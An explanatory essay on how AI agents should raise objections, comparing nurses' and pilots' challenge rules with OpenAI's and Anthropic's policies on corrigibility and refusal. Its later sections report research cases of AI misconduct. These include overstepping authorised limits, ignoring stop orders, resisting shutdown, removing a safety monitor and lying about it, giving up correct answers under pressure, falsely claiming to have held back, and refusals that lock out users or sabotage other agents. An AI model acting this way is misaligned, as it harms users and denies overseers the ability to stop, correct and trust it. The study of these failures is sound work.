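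### The telephoned overdose

Hospitals teach these phrases because staff often obey orders they should question. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses working evening shifts on real hospital wards. An unknown man telephoned each nurse, said he was a doctor, and ordered 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten for a patient. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the order when he arrived. The label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. The hospital did not allow telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list.

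Twenty-one of the 22 nurses prepared to give the drug, which was a sugar pill, before the researchers stopped them. When Hofling's team described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 predicted that they would refuse. Nurses' predictions about their own disobedience were therefore a poor guide to how nurses behaved.

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. A rule about objecting could have helped only these nurses, because the others needed a reason to read the label.

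In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a variation with 18 nurses. A caller again ordered an overdose by telephone, but only two nurses were prepared to give it. Several things had changed:

- **The drug:** it was Valium, which the nurses knew well, so they could recognise the dose as too high.
- **The doctor:** the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew.
- **Other people:** the nurses could talk to colleagues before acting.

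Obedience fell from 95% to 11%, a very large difference even for such small groups. But because Rank and Jacobson changed these conditions together, we can't tell from their experiment how much each one mattered. The two studies were also done in different hospitals eleven years apart, and nurses may have become more willing to question doctors in that time. The familiar name is unlikely to explain the fall by itself, since people usually have more reason to trust a doctor they know, but it may have contributed because a nurse can call a known doctor back.

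An AI agent that receives an urgent message from someone it cannot identify is in much the same position as Hofling's nurses. It would be safer if it knew the normal range for what it was about to do and could check who sent the order. It would also need someone to consult, preferably not another copy of the same model.

### Does training help?

Hospital staff still commonly stay silent about safety concerns. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* (2024) surveyed 771 trainees with clinical experience in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. In the previous month, 88.3% had a concern about patient safety and 68.9% stopped a colleague from making an error, but more than a third stayed silent in a risky situation. Hospital staff interviewed for *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of cancer care, found it especially hard to correct a colleague in front of a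 patient. They often relied on questions and gestures, which the colleague sometimes missed.

The evidence that training changes this is encouraging but limited. The same study cites an experiment in which trainee anaesthetists learned the two-challenge rule and then challenged other doctors more often and more effectively in simulated operations. A 2014 review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training. In three others, more participants said they felt able to speak up, which is weaker evidence, as Hofling's experiment shows. In a randomised experiment that Daniel Raemer and colleagues published in 2016, some of 71 practising anaesthetists took a workshop on speaking up, but it made no significant difference to what they did in a simulated operation.

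### Graded challenge in the cockpit

The two-challenge rule came to hospitals from aviation, where deference had contributed to several crashes. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned that fuel was getting low, but never told the captain plainly that they had to land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. American investigators recommended training captains to listen and other crew members to be more assertive. United began this training in 1981, and airlines around the world now teach it as crew resource management.

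One common method of raising a concern has four levels, known as PACE for *probe*, *alert*, *challenge* and *emergency*. A co-pilot worried about fuel might first ask how much the captain expects to have on landing, then warn that the plane will run short if it keeps circling. If that fails, the co-pilot says that the plane must turn towards the airport now, and finally announces that the situation is an emergency and takes action. A co-pilot can skip the early levels if there is no time for them.

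Many airlines have their own two-challenge rule for the cockpit. If the pilot flying the plane does not respond to two challenges about a dangerous deviation, the other pilot assumes their colleague is incapacitated and takes the controls. A nurse whose two challenges fail goes to a supervisor, but a co-pilot has no supervisor on board and cannot pause the flight to wait for one. Both pilots are also licensed to fly the plane, and the airline has authorised the takeover in advance.

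An AI agent, like a guide dog, could take control this way only if its overseers had agreed beforehand. An operator who doesn't answer two messages may be unconscious, but is much more likely to be busy, or to have read both and decided no reply was needed.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching the same point at the same height near Überlingen, a town in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the display that should have alerted him. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the planes would collide and told the Russian crew to descend.

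Both planes carried TCAS, an automatic system that warns pilots of a possible collision independently of controllers. The two units exchange signals so that they recommend opposite manoeuvres. Seconds after the controller's instruction, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL pilots followed it. The Russian co-pilot said that TCAS was telling them to climb, but a more senior pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS warnings, repeated his instruction. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

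The automatic warning from TCAS was correct, but the controller's instruction would also have worked if the DHL plane had stayed level. The planes collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. German investigators found that the international rules for conflicts between TCAS and a controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. The manual for the Russian plane described TCAS as a backup to the controller. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after a similar conflict.

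The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, clarified its rules in 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts a controller, unless following it would endanger the plane. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the instruction. They tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller must not try to change the plane's path until the pilots report that the conflict is over.

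TCAS gets priority over the controller because it does one narrow job with fresher information than the controller has, and because engineers have tested it extensively. Its priority ends as soon as the planes are clear of each other. People made the rule in advance, and a pilot normally still flies the plane. A general-purpose AI agent that thinks an order is a mistake has few of these qualifications, so Überlingen doesn't show that machines should generally overrule people.

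The hospital could still borrow the method. It could decide beforehand that an ordinary stop order gives the agent up to 40 seconds to finish the current batch, and give operators a separate emergency command that stops the agent at once. An operator who suspected an intruder would use the emergency command. Neither command would require the agent to guess what the operator knew or the operator to argue with the agent.

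### How far each profession may go

| | Lawyer | Engineer | Nurse or surgical team | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the procedure? | Law-breaking likely to injure the organisation substantially | Being overruled when life or property is in danger | A high risk of harm to a patient or colleague | Immediate danger to the flight |
| What are the steps? | Usually ask for reconsideration, then go up to the board if necessary | Notify the employer or client and the appropriate authority | Challenge twice, then go to a supervisor | Challenge in stronger and stronger terms |
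| Who outside may hear of it? | Whoever must know to prevent the injury, if the board fails to act on a clear violation | Public authorities, where appropriate | The two-challenge rule names nobody | Air traffic control |
| What may the subordinate do alone? | Withdraw, unless a court forbids it | Refuse to sign, and withdraw | Halt the work over an essential safety breach | Take the controls if the other pilot does not respond |

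All four professions expect a subordinate to speak plainly to the person in charge if there is time. The number of further steps depends mainly on how much time is left before harm occurs. A lawyer may have weeks to take a concern to the board, while a co-pilot may have seconds. An AI agent can write a report almost instantly, but its overseers need time to read it, so its procedure should depend on how fast they can respond.

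The right to tell outsiders depends more on who would be hurt. The rule for lawyers protects the organisation, which can usually protect itself once its board knows the facts. The people who will cross an engineer's bridge cannot protect themselves, because they have no way of knowing that anyone objected to the design.

Professionals who act alone after being overruled usually stop work or leave. The pilot who takes the controls is the exception, because doing nothing could kill everyone on board. Most AI agents can pause without causing a disaster, and even the hospital could start repairing its records after a sudden stop.

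## What do AI developers ask of their models?

The company that builds an AI model sets its rules about dissent and trains the model to follow them. For lawyers and engineers, such rules come from a professional body or a court. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

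OpenAI and Anthropic both want a model that voices its disagreements and lets people switch it off. They differ over whether the model may refuse work for its own moral reasons.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gave them. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority, and instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
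|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself | Never give detailed steps for making a chemical weapon. |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | Apply different rules to younger users. |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model | Talk only about recipes. |
| User | The person using the product | Fix the memory leak in this program. |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can displace | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a pirate. |

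Web pages, files and the output of other programs have no authority unless an instruction from one of these levels grants it. The model disregards an instruction if it conflicts with a higher one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it is "suspected to be mistaken". A user cannot persuade the model to break a higher-level rule, even by claiming that thousands of people will die otherwise.

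OpenAI tells its models to refuse a request only when the chain of command requires it. A model may politely push back, as a conscientious employee would, when a request seems to go against the user's own interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously.

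If two root-level principles conflict, the model should "default to inaction". This works well for a chatbot, because a person who gets no answer can look elsewhere, but less well for an agent that is already running something. If an agent controls the oxygen supply on a ward, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice, so somebody needs to decide beforehand what a safe state would be.

### Instructions that look like mistakes

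A user might leave out a "not", or paste in an article without noticing an instruction hidden in it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a summary of an article on productivity. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary, ask whether the user intended that instruction, and leave the emails alone until it gets an answer.

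OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and added more cases of this kind. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying when a supplier's bank details have changed. In another new example, a user who once asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets now wants a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether the user wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding, rather than place the order without comment or flatly refuse.

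In all these cases the agent can safely do nothing while it asks, but that is not true of an order to stop. The 2025 rule on mistaken instructions made no exception for such orders, so the agent moving the hospital's patient records could have used it to justify finishing the batch. But other parts of the 2025 text required an agent to make sure that any agents working for it obeyed stop-work requests, and required every job to have a timer that halted the agent until someone renewed its permission.

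OpenAI also told agents to prepare for sudden shutdowns. Before an irreversible step, an agent should consider what would happen if someone stopped it halfway. It might make a backup, test the step first, or record how to undo it. The hospital agent could write each batch to a separate area and switch the hospital over only once the batch was complete. The operator could then stop it at any moment without making any records unreadable. If the database did not allow this, the agent could warn the operator before starting that stopping mid-batch would damage 3,000 records.

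In the 2026 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now waive it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the change, although it may make little difference in practice.

### The oversight rule of October 2026

The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a root-level principle on human oversight, which requires models to remain corrigible. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest account of it. Models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, modify, replace or shut them down, and they must obey instructions to pause or stop. They may not directly or indirectly hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct a modification or evade monitoring. The principle also covers people's control over future models.

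OpenAI's reason is that a model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident, so it should not take precedence over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing the model. The previous version, from August 2026, told models not to make evading shutdown a goal but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

The hospital agent therefore has to obey the order to stop, even if it strongly suspects a mistake. If the rule on mistaken instructions still seemed to conflict with the new one, the agent would default to inaction, which also means stopping.

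A model that disagrees with an authorised decision, or notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, should report this through a legitimate channel if there is one. If a hospital hasn't set up a channel, the agent can tell only the operator, who may be the person making the mistake. In 2025, OpenAI ruled out whistleblowing by the model itself. The company uses automated monitoring to look for misuse and may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious violence, but only after a person has reviewed the case.

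Mowshowitz summarizes OpenAI's general position as warning people when they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that the user may regret it. But it should not act as if the user had already decided against sending the email just because it predicts regret. OpenAI intends the model to handle instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself the same way.

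Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these aims. A week before the new version came out, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases, because several rules lead to the same answer. An order to stop processing a batch of patient records halfway through would be a better example than most, because a helpful model has a real reason to keep going.

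### Claude as a conscientious objector

Anthropic relies more on character and judgement than on ranked rules, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's latest revision has widened this contrast between the two companies. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may disagree with anyone, including Anthropic, and may decline a task that it finds sufficiently unethical. Anthropic calls this acting as a conscientious objector.

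Anthropic allows Claude to object by raising a concern in the conversation, suggesting an alternative, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. Claude may not lie, sabotage the work, do it badly on purpose, copy itself to another computer, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic thinks that reporting serious misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right once other options have failed. But it does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough to allow this, so for now it asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing.

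Anthropic also prohibits Claude from ever doing a few things, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These rules restrict only Claude's own actions and never require it to prevent anything, so Claude can always satisfy them all by refusing. OpenAI's default to inaction has the same effect, but Anthropic achieves it by writing the prohibitions so that they cannot conflict.

| | OpenAI's GPT models | Anthropic's Claude |
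|---|---|---|
| May the model object? | Yes, through legitimate channels | Yes, in the conversation or through a designated channel |
| May it refuse a task on its own moral judgement? | No, only if the chain of command requires it | Yes, if the task is sufficiently unethical |
| Must it help people to retrain or replace models? | It must cooperate | It may decline work that it finds harmful, but may not undermine it |
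| May it resist shutdown? | No | No |
| May it go to outsiders on its own initiative? | No | Not for now |

The second row matters mainly for tasks that are legal but unkind. Suppose a landlord wants a harsh but lawful letter evicting a family in January. A GPT model should write it, perhaps after suggesting a gentler approach. Claude could do the same, or decline if it thought the letter was cruel enough.

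### Can one exception spread?

Some critics think Anthropic gives its models too much room to refuse. Potham and Harms, who want corrigibility to be a model's only goal, would not let it refuse on moral grounds. They worry that a model that learns to refuse to write a cruel letter may also learn to put its own moral judgment above its overseer's instructions. It might then decline to help correct another model, or decide that a bad enough order justifies quiet sabotage, and nobody can list in advance everything it will object to on moral grounds.

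Anthropic also worries that a model that behaves well only because it was told to would have nothing to fall back on if it stopped caring about instructions. It is also concerned that training a model to be obedient and indifferent to harm might make it indifferent in other ways. Its compromise is a model that has its own values but still gives priority to human oversight, and Anthropic accepts that this carries some of the risks of both extremes.

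There is good evidence that narrow training can affect unrelated behavior. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On a selected set of unrelated questions, about a fifth of the model's replies were then disturbing, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, even though the code was the same. The model seems to have learned from what writing the code meant in context as well as from the code itself.

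This experiment suggests that how a model refuses during training matters a great deal. A model that openly declines and leaves the decision to the user is practising something quite different from one that pretends to help while sabotaging the work. The experiment does not show whether a right to refuse would spread.

### Who would the model serve?

The opposite fear, which motivates the proposals for law-following AI, is that a perfectly obedient agent would serve whoever gained control of it. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the highest rules come from OpenAI, so whoever controlled the company could rewrite them. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

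A refusal offers only limited protection against someone who controls the model's training. Researchers have repeatedly removed models' refusals with a small amount of extra training, and a company could do the same to its own model. A refusal gives more protection against someone who can instruct the model but cannot retrain it, such as the fictional General Rennick with his corps of drones. It has some value even inside a company, because the head of the company would need engineers to carry out the retraining, and some of them might object or tell others about it.

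Anthropic also wants Claude to stop helping and become passive if a thief steals it or if Anthropic's official processes involve extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone or resist retraining or shutdown. Corrigibility by definition requires deference only to authorised people, so Anthropic asks for more than corrigibility requires. It has good reason to, because a model willing to fight thieves would also fight its developer if somebody convinced it that the developer was a thief.

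A passive model is of little use to someone who needs work done, and anyone can correct it. It cannot stop a thief from retraining it, but a thief who has the model and the necessary skill could probably retrain it even if it resisted.

### When nobody else can do the work

One common defence of Anthropic's exception is that refusals do little harm. If Claude mistakenly refuses to write an eviction letter, the landlord is annoyed but can still write it in ten minutes. So developers can let a model refuse on ethical grounds without giving it much power over people.

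The same argument also shows that a justified refusal achieves little, because a cruel landlord can also write the letter without the model. Justified and unjustified refusals both become more powerful as people lose the ability to do the work themselves. A fully automated army could defeat a coup by refusing to join it. A model could prevent its own correction by refusing to produce the training data for it, if the company no longer had enough engineers to do the job.

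Refusal is a bigger problem when many copies of a model are running. If one engineer refuses a task, a manager can ask another, but thousands of copies of a model are likely to refuse at the same moment and for the same reason, even without coordinating.

Anthropic's constitution partly covers this situation. If someone asks Claude to create training data that could produce a harmful model, Claude may go ahead, decline or ask for clarification, but it may not secretly corrupt the data. This rule is reasonable while people can produce the data without Claude, but once they cannot, declining comes close to preventing the correction. OpenAI's newer rule requires models to cooperate with being modified or replaced, which avoids this problem. However, it relies heavily on the model's ability to tell who is authorised, since an impostor could ask for the same cooperation.

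A developer can reduce the difficulty by still letting the model decline work that harms other people, but not work that authorised people need to correct an AI system. The developer should also make sure that people can stop and retrain the model without its help, and should practise doing so. Similarly, the hospital could have its staff move a batch of records themselves a few times a year. Otherwise nobody will know whether staff can still easily work around a refusal until the agent refuses something important.

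### Refusals that harm the user

In November 2026, the writer hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, argued that a refusing agent should decline and do nothing more to the user. The essay gives three examples of what it calls destructive refusals:

- **Lockouts:** an agent locks someone out of their own system.
- **Sabotaging other agents:** an agent writes notes into shared memory files to stop other copies from completing the task.
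- **Downgrades:** safeguards detect material about hacking and switch the user to a weaker model. If the material came from an attacker, the user now has a model that is easier to attack.

In the first example, the person could not use their company's AI system for more than 24 hours. hadad imagines the same thing happening at a hospital. During routine maintenance, a safeguard mistakes ordinary work for a cyberattack, and the AI locks the medical records while doctors are performing procedures. Staff may find it hard to persuade the AI to unlock them, because developers train models to resist persuasive excuses that a criminal might also use.

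If an agent locks out anyone who seems to be doing something terrible, an attacker can get an innocent user locked out just by planting a file that makes them look guilty. A real criminal can run the agent on an isolated machine, where a lockout does no damage, so ordinary users would suffer most of the harm. hadad also expects businesses to leave careful developers for less careful ones if the careful developers' products cause outages.

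The essay's argument about training is close to the critics' worry about Claude, although hadad considers refusals necessary. An agent that learns to sabotage its user when it thinks sabotage is justified may also do so in cases its designers did not intend. The essay allows a possible exception for very extreme cases but does not define it. It would have the provider handle account bans and reports to the authorities.

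Two of the three examples, locking out the user and turning other agents against the task, go beyond refusal and are resistance, however good the reason. The downgrade is different because the company's safeguards cause it, and the company can redesign them.

Stopping can also cause harm, though. If the hospital agent decided halfway through a batch that the migration was unethical and stopped, 3,000 records would become unreadable, even if it sent a refusal message. An agent with doubts should raise them before it starts. If it changes its mind later because of new information, and nobody has told it to stop, it should bring the work to a safe point and explain itself, unless continuing for those few seconds would cause the harm it objects to.

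### Objections to retraining

Both companies' rules allow an agent to object to its own retraining. Because the agent has a stake in the outcome, its most useful objections are about facts its developer can check.

Suppose a developer wants to retrain the hospital agent to stop faster, and the agent points out that 400 of the training examples label a safe stop as a failure. An engineer can look at those examples within minutes, but would have nothing to check if the agent argued only that it was already careful enough.

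A developer who keeps a copy of the old model can usually reverse retraining by putting that copy back into service. This weakens the best argument for delaying retraining, which is that some harm is hard to reverse, the same reasoning behind the Austrian rule on suspensive effect. Keeping a copy provides most of the protection that a delay would, without letting the agent decide when its own correction begins.

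An automatic delay would also be easy to abuse. If every objection paused retraining for a day, an agent that objected in each of twenty rounds would add twenty days. An agent with a flawed goal would have a strong motive to do this, and it might keep acting on that goal in the meantime.

An objection to retraining should not by itself delay the retraining, though the developer can choose to wait after reading it. If the developer needs more than a few minutes to decide, it can take the agent out of service during the review, so that the agent gains no extra working time by objecting.

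Even if the developer keeps a copy of the old version, a badly retrained agent could harm patients before anyone noticed, and restoring the copy would not undo that harm, so the developer should test the new version before giving it access to real records. The retrained agent may also no longer object to the change. An agent trained to ignore allergies would probably not report that as a problem. The developer should therefore store the original objection outside the agent, where people can compare it with what happens later.

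### Objections to shutdown

An ordinary shutdown is easier to reverse than retraining, because someone can start the same model again. It may still destroy work in progress or interrupt a service that people depend on. Either is worth reporting, and the agent can do so as it stops or immediately afterwards, but it should not delay the shutdown to wait for an answer.

Deleting the last copy of a model is the only correction of this kind that nobody can reverse. A waiting period makes sense, partly because researchers may later need the model to find out why it misbehaved. The model can stay switched off during this period. The developer should set the same period for every deletion, whether or not the model objects, so that the model has no reason to object merely to gain time and people still have time to discover a mistake.

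### What retiring models ask for

AI companies regularly retire older models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record the model's preferences about how the company develops and uses future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences.

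One of Anthropic's reasons for making retirement less final was safety. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hoped the change would make such behaviour less likely. It also mentioned users who value particular models, researchers who study old ones, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had become attached to a model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure for the interviews and published advice for those users. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, wanted to go on sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a blog. Anthropic also kept the model available to paying customers.

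These interviews let a model state its views but give it no power to delay its retirement. The answers are hard to interpret because Anthropic trained the models it interviewed, and a model's calm about being replaced may simply result from that training. The models' requests can still be useful, because people can judge whether users attached to a model need more support without first settling whether the model cares about them.

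OpenAI's retirement notices are more conventional. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that the company would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90. OpenAI said that few people used them and that it wanted to focus on newer models. The notices cover dates and customers' access, but do not mention interviews with the models or the models' preferences.

OpenAI has, however, reversed a model's retirement because people objected. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

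## Do AI models speak up, and do reporting channels help?

Developers can write rules about when a model should object, but training does not guarantee that the model will follow them. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some models agreed with a person who was plainly wrong, some carried on after a person told them to stop, and some did both.

A corrigible agent should obey a correction but still report the facts as it understands them. If the operator stops the hospital agent and insists that the current batch was already complete, the agent should stop. But if its log shows 3,000 unreadable records, it should not agree that the batch was complete, because the operator would then have no way to notice the mistake.

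### Giving up a correct answer

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it puts agreeing with the user ahead of being accurate. They usually test for this by having the user disagree with the model's answer and counting how often the model changes it. This measure, the flip rate, doesn't distinguish between correcting a real mistake and giving in. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separated the two using about 760,000 replayed conversations across eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

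Each replay contained a question, an answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. Models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again, so Huang and Zhang also ran each conversation without the pushback and subtracted the rate at which models switched answers there. If a model switched in 30% of replays with pushback and 10% without it, the effect would be 20 percentage points.

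Six of the models also did arithmetic problems, where every change of answer is either an improvement or a mistake. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. When it replied without showing any calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one conversation, it worked through 54 rounds of a problem and reached the right answer. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong result.

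Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nearly the opposite. It showed fresh calculations in 15% of its replies without pushback, and in 70–91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. Most of the recalculated answers were right, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than correct ones. Its flip rate alone, meaning how often it changed its answer, would have made this useful habit look like a weakness.

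The wording of the pushback matters too. On a set of moral questions, GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 when the user mildly questioned its answer without offering another. Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 points in the first case and 21.7 in the second. A hospital that tested agents with only one style of mistaken correction could easily choose the wrong agent.

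*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the length of a model's reply determines whether it responds to pushback by correcting itself or by giving in. Even a challenge with no new information can help a model that is allowed to reason before it answers. An agent whose operator doubts its account should therefore reread the log before it replies.

Models may also carry out a request that they have the knowledge to reject. In 2025, Shan Chen and colleagues asked five models to tell patients to switch from one drug to another for safety reasons, although the two were the same drug under its brand and generic names. Some models complied every time. They refused much more often when the prompt said that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) points out that most medical studies of this kind use a single request, so they reveal little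 about how models respond when a user keeps insisting. The models in the drug experiment are now old, but the result suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the only reason a model may fail to object; it may also need to be told that it can.

### Damaging work that was right

An agent that gives in to a false accusation may undo sound work, rather than just give a wrong answer as a chatbot would. *"You're Right, Let Me Fix It"* (2026) tests agents with false accusations of increasing force. In one case, a colleague blames an outage on a firewall rule that the agent had set correctly. In another, a senior database administrator claims that the agent's correct hourly backups are slowing the system down. The agent then faces renewed pressure as a deadline approaches, and can either look for evidence or switch off the backups.

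Coding agents often edit working code when a user mistakenly complains about it. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. The rate fell to between 23% and 50% when the agents kept a record of what they had already tested, which let them ask the user for a failing example instead of rewriting the code. Agents using other safeguards, which started only after the agent had read the complaint, still rewrote files after most mistaken complaints. Agents that kept the record still accepted valid bug reports about unfinished parts of the program.

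The hospital agent could keep a similar record of the batches it has checked. If the operator ordered it to reverse a sound batch, it could point to the check and ask what had gone wrong. It would still have to reverse the batch if the operator confirmed the order.

People also correct coding agents by changing the code themselves. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found user edits in 59% of the real coding sessions it analysed. It then tested how agents respond to wrong edits by having a simulated user make small, plausible changes that conflicted with the task and explain each one in a message. Nine models worked on 200 tasks with and without these changes. The changes lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8 points, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5.

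In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still in place at the end. Some agents had deferred to it, but others may never have noticed it. Tan and colleagues counted a task as solved if the final program passed its tests, so an agent that silently overwrote the user's edit could get full credit, even though a corrigible agent would tell the user about the conflict and let them decide.

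*CoworkerBench* (2026) places agents in an organisation with managers, colleagues and customers. It records 271 failed checks in which the agent knew the rule, or knew who was in charge of the matter, but gave in to someone else. Another 198 failures involved mistakes about instructions, such as applying an order to stop too narrowly or too broadly. These are counts of failures, so they do not measure how often either mistake happens. The second group suggests that making agents more deferential would not solve the whole problem, because an agent willing to obey an order to stop can still misjudge what it covers.

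### Tasks that cannot be done

Sometimes an agent should stop and say that something is wrong even though nobody has pushed back. In *Agentic Abstention* (2026), Han Luo, Bingbing Wen and Lucy Lu Wang altered tasks from existing tests so that some became impossible. For example, the product the user wanted might be missing from the online shop. They measured whether agents stopped, and how soon. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, reports that most of the 13 models they tested stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have. Agents stopped promptly even less often.

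*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of tasks so that an agent could not score well by always refusing. The two tasks in a pair were identical except for one detail that made the second unsafe or impossible to complete properly. An agent passed a pair only if it completed the sound task and either declined the flawed one or asked a question about it. Of 17 models, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the 263 pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones.

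In some tasks, the flaw became apparent only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already given the agent the warning, and the agent went ahead anyway. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before raising the contradiction in the rebooking instructions. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

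Agents also sometimes acted and then claimed to have held back. This happened in only 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, but it is particularly dangerous because the user would believe that no harm had been done. An overseer should therefore check an agent's objection against a record of its actions. If the hospital agent reports that it has stopped and is worried about 3,000 records, the overseer should check both statements against the log.

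### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directed alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages anyway.

From her phone, Yue told the agent to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the Mac mini it was working on and shut down its processes there. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

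The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox held far more mail, and the agent had to condense its working history to make room. Yue said that this caused the agent to lose her instruction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). When she later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent said yes and admitted violating it. That reply is weak evidence that the agent still had the instruction when it acted, since a model can produce a plausible apology either way.

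The lost instruction may explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored Yue's orders to stop. It may not have processed new messages until it finished what it was doing, or it may have read them and continued. Either way, an operator needs an off switch that works without the agent's cooperation. A rule such as "ask before acting" can also be lost if it exists only in a conversation that the agent later condenses. Yue could have lost much less if the email account itself had required her approval for every deletion.

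In experiments designed to test for shutdown resistance, some models have disabled or avoided a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task.

### Going beyond what the user allowed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents overstep their instructions. They collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to find a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. An agent that posts the user's code on the forum from the user's account has exceeded its authority, even if it then finds the right solution.

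Four models attempted each task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% between set-ups, and more reasoning made almost no difference. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when the pressure came from malicious text. A hospital that protected its agent only against attackers would therefore leave much of this overstepping unaddressed.

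Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday work. Each run also lasted at most five minutes, and the scoring counted only particular violations listed in advance, so an agent could have broken some other limit without adding to the total.

Agents could consult a simulated user at any time. They overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they did so before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the type of task and other features of the set-up. This does not prove that asking prevents violations, since an agent that recognises a boundary is probably more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. But when agents did ask, the simulated user rejected any proposal that went too far.

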